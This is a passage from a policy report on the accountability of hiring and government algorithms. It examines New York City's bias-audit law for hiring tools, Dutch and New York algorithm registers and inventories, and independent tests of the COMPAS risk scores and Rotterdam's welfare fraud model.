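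The city's rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, partly for this reason, but this means the results don't cover the smallest groups. *Null Compliance* found that employers had omitted 20% of the ratios on these grounds, mostly those for Indigenous applicants.

The low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found may well reflect both real disparities and chance. None came from comparing men with women alone. Of the sets of results by race, or by race and sex, that had a low ratio, 41% showed a non-white group passing at less than four-fifths of a white group's rate. The others had no clear pattern.

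#### When applicants do not give their race or sex

Many applicants leave the demographic questions blank, and the audits exclude these applicants from the impact ratios. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for most.

To work out how much this could matter, the researchers took each group in turn, assumed that every applicant with missing information belonged to it, and calculated the lowest and highest selection rates it could have had. They kept the most successful group's rate the same. If a group has *n* known applicants, *s* of whom advanced, and *x* applicants have missing information, its selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

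Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, and another 50 applicants do not give their sex. The women's impact ratio in the published audit would be 0.8, just high enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule. The researchers' method gives a wide range instead of a single number.

| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Women who advanced | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
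|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a published audit | 40 of 100 | 40% | 0.80 |
| All women, and none advanced | 40 of 150 | 26.7% | 0.53 |
| All women, and all advanced | 90 of 150 | 60% | 1.20 |

So the same published figure could come from a tool that passes women at about half the rate of men, or from one that favours women. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that both extremes are unlikely. By this method, 70% of the ratios they could test might actually be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%.

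An employer can narrow the range without asking the 50 applicants their sex, because it knows how many of them advanced. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report this number, but Local Law 144 does not require it.

#### Invented applicants and borrowed data

An auditor can use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants for a statistically sound audit. About 16% of the reports did so, 75% used records of real applicants, and the researchers could not tell what the rest used. Some auditors produced the scores with a random number generator. With random scores and enough invented applicants, an audit will find that all groups do about equally well, regardless of how the tool affects real applicants.

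Audits that use real applicants' data may also reveal little about a particular employer, because auditors can pool data from many companies that use the same tool. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools sold by HireVue, a hiring software company, and the results appeared to come partly from the same analyses. A JetBlue applicant could not learn from the company's audit how JetBlue itself was using the software.

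For tools that score applicants, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers interview half of their applicants. If a tool scored 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each scored above the median, the audit would report a ratio of 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviewed only the ten highest scorers and all ten were men, every woman would be rejected.

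Comparing reports from successive years was of limited use for judging whether the tools were improving. Of the 25 reports from 2023 that Gerchick and colleagues found, only 13 had a counterpart from 2024, and some of those seemed to reuse data from the same period. Employers often erased the earlier report by posting the new one at the same web address. Without a version number, readers would also find it hard to tell whether a ratio had improved because the software was better or just because the applicants were different.

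### Two complaints in two years

The city waited for complaints about hiring tools, but the department received only two in the law's first two years, according to the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit, as reported by Hoodline (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's helpline. According to DLA Piper, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. In one case, the helpline directed the caller to the employer accused of breaking the law.

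That last detail comes from Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post by DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and carried out the overlapping HireVue ones. Misrouting can't be the main reason for so few complaints, though. If three in four real complaints were also misrouted, the two that arrived would suggest about eight attempts, in a city with millions of workers. Most applicants probably never knew they had anything to complain about.

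The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. A proper investigation might confirm fewer violations.

Noncompliance might also be much more common across the city. Researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had compiled lists of companies with published audits, and the department took the 32 names from those lists. It therefore checked only employers that had at least tried to comply. In this review, it could not have found companies that use a covered tool and publish nothing, which is a more serious violation.

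The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The first point is weak, because null compliance makes such evidence very hard to find without an investigation. The second is more persuasive. In June 2025, then-commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the city council that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described its approach as "education-first".

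*Null Compliance* says that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. But according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's staff concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it.

The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations and part of another. It promised to fix the routing of complaints, check audits more carefully and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, the two changes that would have done the most to reduce null compliance.

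#### Enforcement in 2026

Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026 and appointed Samuel Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, to run the department. The department's first priorities under him were hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership*. In the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

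In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools, and noted that the department enforcing Local Law 144 now had more money, more staff and a new research division. There is still no sign of a fine under the law. In August, the employment lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) still described the Comptroller's audit as the law's main recent development. They contrasted New York with Illinois, where a law in force since January 2026 requires notice and also prohibits the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions.

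New York's council has considered smaller changes. Hoodline reported that a bill from May 2026 would create an office to take complaints about unlawful uses of AI and recommend enforcement. The office could help applicants who suspect a tool rejected them unfairly, but most applicants have no way of knowing whether one did. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. The study covers only the city's own workforce, so it will not show what happened to people who applied to private companies.

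### Who used the audits

The law's supporters expected applicants to read the audits and avoid companies with biased tools, which would push employers to use fairer tools. There is almost no evidence that this happened. *Null Compliance* concluded that none of the 13 distinct reports it collected explained enough to guide an applicant's decision. Applicants who acted on the information would also have to give up a chance at a job, which few people who need work are able to do.

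Researchers read the audits most closely. Gerchick and colleagues built a public tracker of them, and the city used such lists to choose which companies to review, so the researchers' unpaid work partly made up for the lack of an official repository. This gave the Comptroller a sample for testing the city's enforcement. The audits therefore helped expose a weak regulator, but that falls well short of helping rejected applicants.

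Lawyers seem to have had influence mainly by advising employers on whether the law covered them and whether to publish their audits. Lawyers could also have used low ratios to bring discrimination claims, but neither *Null Compliance* nor *Auditing the Audits* describes a lawsuit that began with a published audit.

Employers choosing software are the most plausible users of the information, since they have money to spend and a legal reason to avoid biased tools. Some vendors post audits themselves, presumably to reassure these customers. But vendors can claim much more than the evidence supports. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not report how many applicants were in each group. Gerchick and colleagues also describe an auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, and they found no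 published audit in which it had failed one. An employer comparing products would learn very little from a test that every product passes. None of the three studies measured whether audits changed what employers bought.

None of these studies measured hiring outcomes either. They examined websites, practitioners and published reports, and did not compare who got jobs before and after the law.

### The case for the law

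The best defence of Local Law 144 is that its benefits may come before any audit results are published. A vendor that knows its customers will need an audit has a reason to test its product early. Suppose it finds an impact ratio of 0.7 for women, removes a question that penalises career breaks, and reaches 0.85 on the next test. The public would see only the 0.85, and a critic might conclude that the law had uncovered nothing. The improvement might also reach applicants in Chicago, because the vendor has little reason to keep selling the worse version there.

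*Null Compliance* criticizes the law but takes a similar view of how it could work. The researchers thought the law was most likely to change the industry by making employers pause, measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. The company that chose not to use such tools for New York jobs offers some support for this.

Published ratios could be high because vendors fixed their tools or because employers hid bad results. Vendors' dated test results and version histories could help distinguish these explanations. If vendors were responding to the law, a tool's ratios on similar applicants should have risen shortly before its first public audit. Auditors' files would show how many finished audits were never published. The city could also require auditors to register each audit before starting it, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, so that outsiders could count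 the missing ones.

The low ratios in 53% of published audits show that vendors had not fixed every problem before publication and that employers had not hidden every unflattering number.

Even the narrow definition might do some good by leading employers to give software less influence over who gets the job. An employer that makes a tool's score count for 60% of a decision could escape the law by cutting it to a third, equal with an interview and a work sample. *Null Compliance* accepts that the exemption may encourage this. Whether applicants gain depends on how fair the interviewers are and whether hiring managers follow the new weights.

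The students searched in the first few months, and Gerchick and colleagues stopped collecting data after sixteen months, so defenders can also argue that the studies came too early. Consumer Reports called the law a "starting gun" and credited it with creating a market for independent auditors. That was reasonable when the law was new, but it is less convincing more than three years after enforcement began, when employers still decide whether the law covers them and the city has issued no known fines.

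Employers hold most of the records that would settle whether the law reduced harm. Researchers could compare the share of each group that received job offers before and after July 2023 at companies with offices in both New York City and New Jersey. If the women's impact ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85 in the city and from 0.75 to 0.78 in New Jersey, the law might account for 0.07 of the city's 0.10 gain. But if the law had led vendors to improve their software for all customers, the New Jersey offices would benefit too, and the comparison would understate the law's effect. A better study would also include employers whose vendors had no customers in New York.

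## Interviews and document studies: algorithm registers in Amsterdam, Helsinki and beyond

Algorithm registers describe what a government's tools are for, but usually give few numbers on how the tools treat people. New York's hiring law, by contrast, makes employers publish numbers about a tool but hardly anything about how it works. Researchers have studied registers mostly by reading policy documents and interviewing the officials who build them and the people who might use them.

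### The first eight entries

Helsinki and Amsterdam opened their registers in September 2020, both built by Saidot, a Finnish company. Both cities planned to add more systems that autumn, but progress was slow. In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen (2021) counted five entries in Helsinki's register and three in Amsterdam's.

Helsinki's entries were mostly for chatbots that helped residents with city services. Amsterdam listed a system that checked parked cars, a program that sent complaints about public spaces to the right department, and an algorithm that estimated how likely someone was to be illegally renting out their home to tourists. A wrong estimate from the rental algorithm could send inspectors to an innocent household, so Cath and Jansen understated the risk when they called the entries "largely uncontentious".

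Cath and Jansen were right, however, that the registers had gaps. Neither Amsterdam nor Helsinki listed any system used in welfare or law enforcement. Amsterdam's register also covered only the city's own systems, so the parking entry left out scanning cars operated by private companies. The city had listed an experiment that used gait recognition to monitor crowds, but not police trials of facial recognition in the same places. During 2021 Amsterdam took two entries off the register's homepage, including one on using gait recognition to check that people kept 1.5 metres apart during the pandemic. Cath and Jansen could not find out why the entries were removed.

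### What an Amsterdam entry contains

Amsterdam's register no longer stands alone. On 1 January 2025 the city merged it into the Dutch government's national register, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026). Every entry in the national Algorithm Register has a short summary with the same fields. Here are two of Amsterdam's:

| Field | Subletting model | Telephone voicebot |
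|---|---|---|
| Description | Uses data to help detect illegal subletting of social housing; development began in 2020 | Recognises the subject of a caller's question |
| Publication category | Impactful algorithms | Impactful algorithms |
| Impact assessment | "Field not filled in" | A data protection impact assessment and an ethical guide |
| Status | Out of use | In use |
| Last change | 10 September 2025 | 10 September 2025 |

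The voicebot's entry lists a data protection impact assessment, which is a study of the privacy risks of handling people's data. That field is blank in the entry for the model that looked for illegal subletters. An official may have skipped the field for a system the city had already dropped, so a tenant whom the model flagged cannot tell from the blank whether anyone assessed it.

Officials updated ten entries that day, most of them Amsterdam's, and seven had nothing in the impact assessment field. Four of those seven covered systems no longer in use. Another covered a system that Amsterdam still uses to enforce the speed limit on its waterways and classes as impactful. Ten entries are far too few to estimate what share of the whole register has that field empty.

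Some descriptions are also unhelpful. Two of the ten summaries consist of a single sentence, which the register automatically translates as "This algorithm falls under Digital moat." (The Dutch word also means canal.) No summary field covers how many people a tool flagged, or how many of them had done nothing wrong.

### Who has to publish

The national register began in December 2022 with just over a hundred algorithms from twelve government bodies, according to *Beyond transparency*, an article in *Compact*, a consultancy's journal. One interior ministry document dates the launch to early 2022, and another to early 2023. The register had 675 entries at the start of 2025 and 1,432 by May 2026. More than 500 bodies now take part, and the ministry wants 1,600 entries by the end of 2026.

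No Dutch law requires government bodies to register their algorithms. The ministry's guidance places AI systems that count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act in category A and other "impactful" algorithms in category B. Government policy was to publish both categories by the end of 2025. Bodies may add other algorithms to the register.

Parliament has repeatedly pressed for faster progress and asked the government to consider a legal duty. In September 2025 the state secretary responsible, E. van Marum, replied in an interior ministry letter that a duty was not appropriate for now (Ministerie van BZK, 2025). An internal note from that June, *Oplegnota t.b.v. traject onderzoeken mogelijke verplichting Algoritmeregister* (Ministerie van BZK, 2025), gives the reasons. Officials thought a law would slow registration, take a lot of time and money, and require expensive supervision.

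The last reason matters because a duty to register does little unless somebody checks for missing algorithms, and the ministry did not want to pay for those checks. It relied instead on agreements between public bodies and on a framework that auditors could later test them against. Van Marum also asked the government's internal auditors to examine the quality and completeness of the entries.

Even a category A or B algorithm can stay out of the register. Ministerie van BZK (2025) explained in a November letter that agencies may withhold a fraud detection model, or some of its risk indicators, if fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection, but must be able to justify the exception. Digital Government reported that the Dutch competition regulator similarly describes some of its algorithms only in broad terms. As with SyRI, secrecy is therefore most likely for the tools that pose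 the greatest risk to innocent people.

The same letter addressed parliament's demand that the government tell people whenever automated risk selection had led to a decision about them. Van Marum agreed that if an algorithm prompts a fraud check, and the check leads to a decision, the decision should mention the algorithm and preferably link to its register entry. People who received such a decision would then have a reason to consult the register. But a person whom officials wrongly investigate and then clear may never receive one. Van Marum could not say whether agencies could explain why the algorithm had selected a particular person.

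### How much is missing

The most often quoted figure comes from the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024). The court asked 70 national government organisations to list the AI systems they had used or experimented with. They reported 433, of which only 22 (5%) were in the register.

Comparing the 22 registered systems with all 433 makes the register look less complete than it was. Only 120 of the 433 were in use. Another 167 were experiments under way, 141 had ended, and the status of five was unknown. Many of these did not belong in the register, because the ministry does not expect agencies to list an experiment that never affected anyone. If all 22 registered systems were in use, the register covered about 18% of the AI in use, which is still low. But the true number of systems could be higher, because the organisations supplied the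 list themselves and the Court of Audit did not check it.

The Court of Audit also found that organisations could show they had weighed the risks for only 46% of the systems. They classed 30 systems as high-risk but had made no risk assessment for a third of them. The court pointed out that organisations have an incentive to avoid the high-risk label, because it brings strict legal requirements. The Dutch data protection authority later found that organisations often describe AI systems as mere algorithms, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). So a system can escape scrutiny if its owner leaves it off the list or puts it in a milder category.

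Agencies vary a lot in how much they have registered. In 2025 the Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that the tax office had 84 impactful algorithms. The office had covered 39 of them in 35 register entries, combining some. The benefits authority, whose risk model figured in the childcare scandal, would not finish registering its algorithms until 2026.

The Ministerie van Sociale Zaken reported that the social insurance bank had done better, publishing every high-risk and impactful algorithm it knew of, plus five it was not required to publish. The Benefits Intelligence Agency, which once ran the data matching for SyRI, counted 16 impactful algorithms, down from 25 in the previous year's letter, and said none of the 16 selected people by risk. Part of the drop came from a service that had ended, but outside readers can't check what explains the rest.

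In February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, rated progress on registration "insufficient", as it had the summer before. Its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) says the public can see only a selection of algorithms because there is almost no obligation to register them, and calls for a legal duty soon. The newest source, Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), from late October, reports that entries are incomplete and that algorithms which public bodies buy from suppliers are a blind spot. A town that buys benefits software, for example, may not know that it contains an algorithm worth registering.

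European law may eventually fill some of the gaps. From December 2027, public bodies must study the effects of certain high-risk AI systems on fundamental rights before using them, according to Gemeente.nu's *FRIA voor AI-systemen komt eraan* (2026). For now, the Ministerie van BZK only recommends human rights assessments. It promised to tell parliament by the end of 2026 whether it would make them more binding.

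### Why watchdogs did not find the registers useful

A fuller register would help only if somebody used it. In the main study of this question, *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people in the Netherlands and analysed 33 policy documents. Some interviewees worked for public organisations that had built registers. The others came from oversight authorities and "societal watchdogs" (groups outside government that try to hold it to account), the most likely expert users of the registers.

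Neither kind of expert user found the registers useful. Nieuwenhuizen also found that public organisations were selective about what they disclosed. She concluded that the registers were not yet a meaningful tool for transparency, and called them "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for the organisations that fill them in.

*AI Registers for Public Organizations* (Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet, 2023), a presentation, explains the reasons in more detail. It gives interim results from 20 of the interviews: six with responsible managers, seven with oversight authorities and seven with watchdogs. Interviewees complained that the registers had no legal basis, no clear goal, no particular audience and nobody checking them. One recalled that the original aim was to let citizens verify that no unlawful discrimination was taking place. The interviewee said the aim had since become "more transparency",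 which was too vague to judge the register by. Almost any description would meet that newer aim, but citizens would need results broken down by group to check for discrimination.

Users also wanted different things. One interviewee mainly wanted to know which algorithms were running, to track risks. Another wanted to know how officials maintained a system, what checks they had built in and when they planned to retire it. A single public summary has trouble serving both. Rotterdam's auditors similarly concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whom that city's register was supposed to inform, according to *The map is not the territory* (2025), a workshop paper. Readers found it too technical for residents and not technical enough for experts. The paper suggests using each entry to point different readers to more detailed documents elsewhere in the organisation. This seems sensible if those documents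 exist and outsiders can open them.

The interviews are several years old. Nieuwenhuizen had finished 20 of the 27 by October 2023, when the national register was still new. A watchdog might find a register with 1,432 entries more useful than one with a few hundred. Van Marum wrote in a September 2025 letter that regulators, researchers and other governments were increasingly using the register, but he gave only the number of entries and no figures on use.

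City councillors can question the officials responsible for an algorithm, so a register should be useful to them. Kersing, Oldenhof and colleagues (2025), in *Catching the bad apples to keep up the good work*, analysed documents and videos of council and committee meetings in one large Dutch city from 2016 to 2023. Councillors rarely discussed the data systems the city used in work and welfare, and when they did, it was mostly in reaction to a scandal or criticism. Councillors and aldermen said they lacked time and knowledge. Officials also split each issue into technical, ethical and political parts and sent these to different meetings, so nobody debated the system as a whole. The study didn't test whether a register changes this, but it suggests that publishing one would not by itself start a debate. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) likewise found that several safeguards for democratic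 control of municipal algorithms were missing, though it says such control requires knowing which algorithms are in use.

The journalists who exposed the LSI neighbourhood projects relied on freedom-of-information requests. They might have learned from a register where to send those requests, if agencies had listed the projects' risk models in it.

### Did preparing entries change the agencies?

Nieuwenhuizen's more hopeful finding is about the organisations themselves, which have to find out which algorithms they have before they can fill in a register. Van Vliet, who studied six Dutch government organisations, describes a sequence in which staff take an inventory, classify each system by its risk and its effect on citizens, collect the documentation, review it for publication, publish it and keep it up to date. At any of the early steps, they may discover that nobody has assessed a system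 or that nobody is responsible for it.

Interviewees said that this raised awareness, helped to identify risks and improved decisions. Nieuwenhuizen calls one such mechanism a "disciplining effect", meaning that officials take more care because outsiders might look. On this view, a register could do some good even if nobody read it, as long as officials believed someone might.

The evidence for this disciplining effect is thin. The 2025 article calls the effect "potential". The interviewee quoted in the 2023 presentation reasoned that public scrutiny makes civil servants work properly and predicted that it would probably do the same for algorithms. Others described the opposite tendency. One said that organisations wanted a register but did not provide the means to maintain it, so it became "a kind of token gesture". A policy officer admitted that debating algorithms with citizens "sounds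 good in a policy guideline" and that the organisation was still working out how to do it.

Amsterdam's officials do say that openness affects how they work. Lisette Kalshoven, who leads the city's work on digital rights, told Digital Government that openness about an algorithm pushes an organisation to stay critical and to keep checking that the algorithm complies with the law. But Amsterdam also introduced internal checks for privacy, bias and legality in 2020, the year its register opened, and those checks could have made officials just as careful without any publication. Van Marum's letter doesn't isolate the effect of the national register either, because it attributes officials' growing awareness to the register, the government's algorithm framework, human rights assessments and the AI Act together.

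Interviews are a good way to learn whether people use a register, what they wanted from it and what they did instead. An oversight official, for example, knows whether the entries are useful for inspections. Interviews are much weaker evidence about harm, even when everyone is honest. Suppose an official preparing an entry notices that a fraud model uses postcodes and removes them. The official would rightly describe this in an interview as an improvement. But if the agency has the staff for 1,000 investigations a year, it will still carry out 1,000. If 200 of them used to uncover fraud and 250 do now, the number of innocent people investigated falls from 800 to 750. If the new model finds fraud no more often than the old one, 800 innocent people still face an investigation, although perhaps in different neighbourhoods. Neither the official nor an interviewer could know which had happened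 without counting how many investigations uncovered fraud before and after the change.

### Floridi against Cath and Jansen

The argument over what registers are for began within weeks of the launch. The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the two cities' registers in an editorial letter, *AI as a public service* (2020). He saw AI as a utility that could help run complicated cities, and thought that fear of it was stopping society from benefiting. He argued that the registers could normalise AI and create a culture in which users of public services watch the systems and so "determine the behaviour" of them. If the lists were short, he thought, cities could easily add to them.

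Cath and Jansen replied that this normalising was the problem. Both had done fieldwork in the Netherlands, and they argued that a list of harmless chatbots makes a city's use of AI look harmless in general, while the systems that hurt people stay off the list. They called the result "ethics theater". They accepted that registers were a laudable first step but expected governments to leave out the most sensitive systems for political reasons. They also thought Floridi had skipped the earlier question of whether cities should use AI for these tasks at all.

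Their forecast about sensitive systems has turned out partly wrong. The national register now includes risk selection algorithms from the tax and social insurance authorities, and Amsterdam has listed its model for finding illegal subletters. Floridi was more accurate on that point, though "easily" was optimistic, because ministries have needed years and a series of parliamentary motions, and they can still withhold fraud models.

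The later evidence on accountability favours Cath and Jansen. Floridi's hope depended on people watching, but Nieuwenhuizen's interviews suggest that even professional watchdogs got little from the registers. None of these studies shows residents using an entry to change how a system treats them. Both sides expected the registers to make the public more accepting of AI, though for opposite reasons. None of the studies measured this, but a website with few readers probably has little effect on public opinion.

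Some agencies seem to have learned things about their own systems by filling in the register forms, so "theater" is a bit harsh, because it implies that the work is done only for show. But the benefit is modest, and it is a management benefit that an internal inventory could also have provided.

### New York's compulsory inventory

New York City's Local Law 35 requires city agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year, and the city's technology office publishes the list. The number of reported tools rose from 31 in 2022 to 46 in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 86 in 2025, according to the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). Nineteen agencies reported those 86 tools, and another 39 reported none. The list separates tools that agencies first used in 2025 from older ones, so readers can begin to distinguish new use from better reporting.

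A tool belongs on the list only if it uses AI, predictive analytics or a similar method, and makes or assists policy decisions that materially affect the public's rights, benefits, safety or interests. Each agency applies these criteria to its own tools.

The entries have more detail than the Dutch summaries. One covers a model that the city's child welfare agency has used since 2018 to rank open investigations by the likelihood of severe harm to a child within 24 months. Short fields list the type of computation (ranking), how often staff use it (daily), its level of autonomy ("informative") and the vendor (none). Longer fields describe how a quality assurance team, which can review only about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year, uses the ranking to choose them. Neither that team nor the investigators see the scores. The agency built the model from its own records, with 815,284 observations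 for training and 205,241 for testing.

This is a good description, and a worried parent could learn from it whether the caseworker at the door has seen a score. But the entry gives the size of the test without the result, and it includes no error rate or comparison between racial groups. Readers therefore can't tell whether the model mostly finds children in danger or families the agency has investigated before.

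In the summer of 2025, the technology office held four feedback sessions on its algorithm list in public libraries in Queens, each with 10 to 30 people. It then asked agencies for more detail about data and vendors, and added questions on autonomy and frequency of use. This is one of the few recorded cases of residents changing an algorithm list. At most 120 people took part, and their feedback changed the form agencies fill in but did not change the tools.

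Mandatory reporting has not made New York City's list complete. At a council hearing in October 2024, Alex Foard of the technology office said that agencies had achieved "100% compliance" in all four years, presumably meaning that every agency had sent in its report (citymeetings.nyc, *Q&A on agency compliance and changes in reporting methodology*, 2024). Council member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked about a tool for spotting defects in building facades. The State Comptroller had identified the tool at the Department of Buildings, but it was not on the city's list. Foard replied that each agency decides what to report and certifies that it has complied, and "we accept that certification" (citymeetings.nyc, *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports*, 2024).

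Gutiérrez asked the office to go back to the department, and Foard agreed. The department reported no tools for 2025 either. It may have stopped using the facade tool or decided that it fails one of the three tests, but the inventory does not give reasons for leaving a tool out. The city's reports used to give both the number of tools that agencies had identified and the number they reported, so readers could tell how many were missing. By its 2023 report, the city had stopped giving the number identified.

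The New York State Comptroller published its first audit of New York City's AI governance in February 2023. By then Mayor Eric Adams had abolished the post of algorithms officer and moved the work to a new central technology office (City & State, 2023). The follow-up audit of 27 August 2026 found that the office had only partly carried out each of the three original recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive. Agencies were still not reporting their AI tools clearly to the office or to the public. City & State (2026) reported that the city had no complete inventory and no formal process for hearing the public's concerns, and that some of its risk assessments were voluntary.

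These criticisms closely match the Dutch data protection authority's, although New York has a reporting law and the Netherlands does not. The authority may well be right that a legal duty would produce more entries, but New York's experience suggests that it would not reveal a tool if the owner has decided that the tool doesn't count. The Dutch interior ministry was at least realistic to assume that a duty would need paid supervisors.

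Laws that the New York City Council passed in 2025 required the city to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026. The office must analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and create a process for public complaints. By early September, according to City & State, the city had budgeted for six posts and had announced nothing further about the office's work.

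## Independent tests: what outsiders found when they obtained models and data

Algorithm registers rarely include error rates, so outsiders usually have to test a tool themselves to find out whether it treats people fairly. Reporters and auditors did this for COMPAS in Florida and for Dutch fraud checks in Rotterdam, in Amsterdam and at the national student finance agency. The conclusions they could draw depended on whether they had the model, records of what happened to the people it scored, or both.

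### COMPAS scores in Broward County

ProPublica chose Broward County because it was a large user of COMPAS and Florida has strong open-records laws. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the sheriff's office gave ProPublica the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 after a records request. The reporters kept only the scores of the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release. They then matched names and birth dates with court and jail records to see who was arrested again within two years.

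The outside testers measured errors across thousands of people without seeing the formula that Eric Loomis had wanted. They could do this because they had the scores and knew what happened to those people afterward.

The best-known result, published in 2016, is that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants medium or high risk. It had rated 48% of white reoffenders low risk, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders.

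Northpointe replied that the scores were equally predictive for both groups, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same rating were about equally likely to reoffend. ProPublica's own counts roughly support this.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Medium or high score, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
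| Low score, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Reoffenders among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |

Northpointe and ProPublica both counted 805 Black and 349 white defendants who had medium or high scores but did not reoffend. Northpointe divided each count by the number of defendants of that race with medium or high scores, while ProPublica divided it by the number who did not reoffend. The two measures can disagree because 51% of the Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

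For example, suppose a tool scores two groups of 100 people each, and 50 people in the first group reoffend but only 20 in the second. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group, it therefore flags 50 people, 30 who reoffend and 20 who do not, so it wrongly flags 40% of the 50 people who do not reoffend. In the second group, it flags 20 people, 12 who reoffend and 8 who do not, so it wrongly flags only 10% of the 80 people who do not reoffend.

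In general, if *p* is a group's reoffending rate, *v* is the share of flagged people who reoffend and *t* is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, then

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

If *p* differs between two groups, an imperfect tool cannot have the same *v*, the same *t* and the same false positive rate for both.

The formula doesn't determine which measure is fair. Northpointe's measure matters to a judge who wants a score of seven to mean the same thing for every defendant. This report's definition of harm is closer to ProPublica's measure, which matters to defendants who would not have reoffended. The data also count a new arrest as reoffending, so if police arrest Black residents more readily for the same behaviour, the gap between the 51% and 39% reoffending rates partly reflects policing.

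*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had also made a mistake in assembling the data, which inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it barely changes the false positive rates, but the 63% and 59% figures were probably too high.

There is no sign that the county dropped the scores or that Northpointe changed its formula because of the analysis. ProPublica did not measure how many of the wrongly flagged defendants spent longer in jail because of a score, so the number of people harmed is unknown. The findings had more influence in Wisconsin, where the state Supreme Court cited them in Loomis less than two months after publication. They contributed to the caution about minority offenders in the written warning.

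### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

Lighthouse Reports wanted models, along with their code and training data, and sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Rotterdam was the only city to release a working model, and that took nearly two years.

Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the city first released the source code, the list of variables and its internal evaluations. In autumn 2022 it agreed to hand over the model but refused to share the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of the data instead. The reporters opened the code behind the charts and found real records of individuals, without names or postcodes. The city admitted that this "should not have happened" and asked them to delete the data. The reporters kept the records until they had published their analysis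 with WIRED in March 2023.

The model gave each of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a score between 0 and 1, and officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year. It used 315 variables, including age, gender, neighbourhood, relationships and money problems. About 20 concerned language, and others recorded caseworkers' opinions, including comments on a person's appearance.

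To test a variable, the reporters copied the data, changed only that variable and ran the copies through the model. For gender, they recorded everyone as a man in one copy and as a woman in the other. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to land in the high-risk group, and people who struggled with Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as fluent speakers. When the reporters recorded everyone as a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they recorded everyone as a single Dutch man.

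Parents made up 1.7 times their expected share of the high-risk group, but changing only whether someone was a parent had a much smaller effect, so most of that gap came from other traits that parents share. Age had the largest effect, with younger people scoring higher. The training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880, so the model's scores for that group were based on little data.

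Unlike ProPublica, the reporters knew how the model worked but not which people had actually broken a rule, because the city withheld the outcomes. They could show that women scored higher than otherwise identical men, but could not calculate a false positive rate for either group.

In its own evaluation, Rotterdam rated the model only 50% more accurate than picking people at random. Random checks found some irregularity in about 21% of cases. If "more accurate" refers to the share of investigations that found something, 1,000 investigations using the model would have caught about 315 people who had broken a rule, compared with 210 at random, and the other 685 people investigated would have done nothing wrong. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell called the model "essentially random guessing", which is slightly harsher than the city's figure suggests.

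Rotterdam accepted the findings. It replied that its own tests had indicated the same thing, that it had changed the variables four times, and that it now considered the language variables an unacceptable stand-in for migration background.

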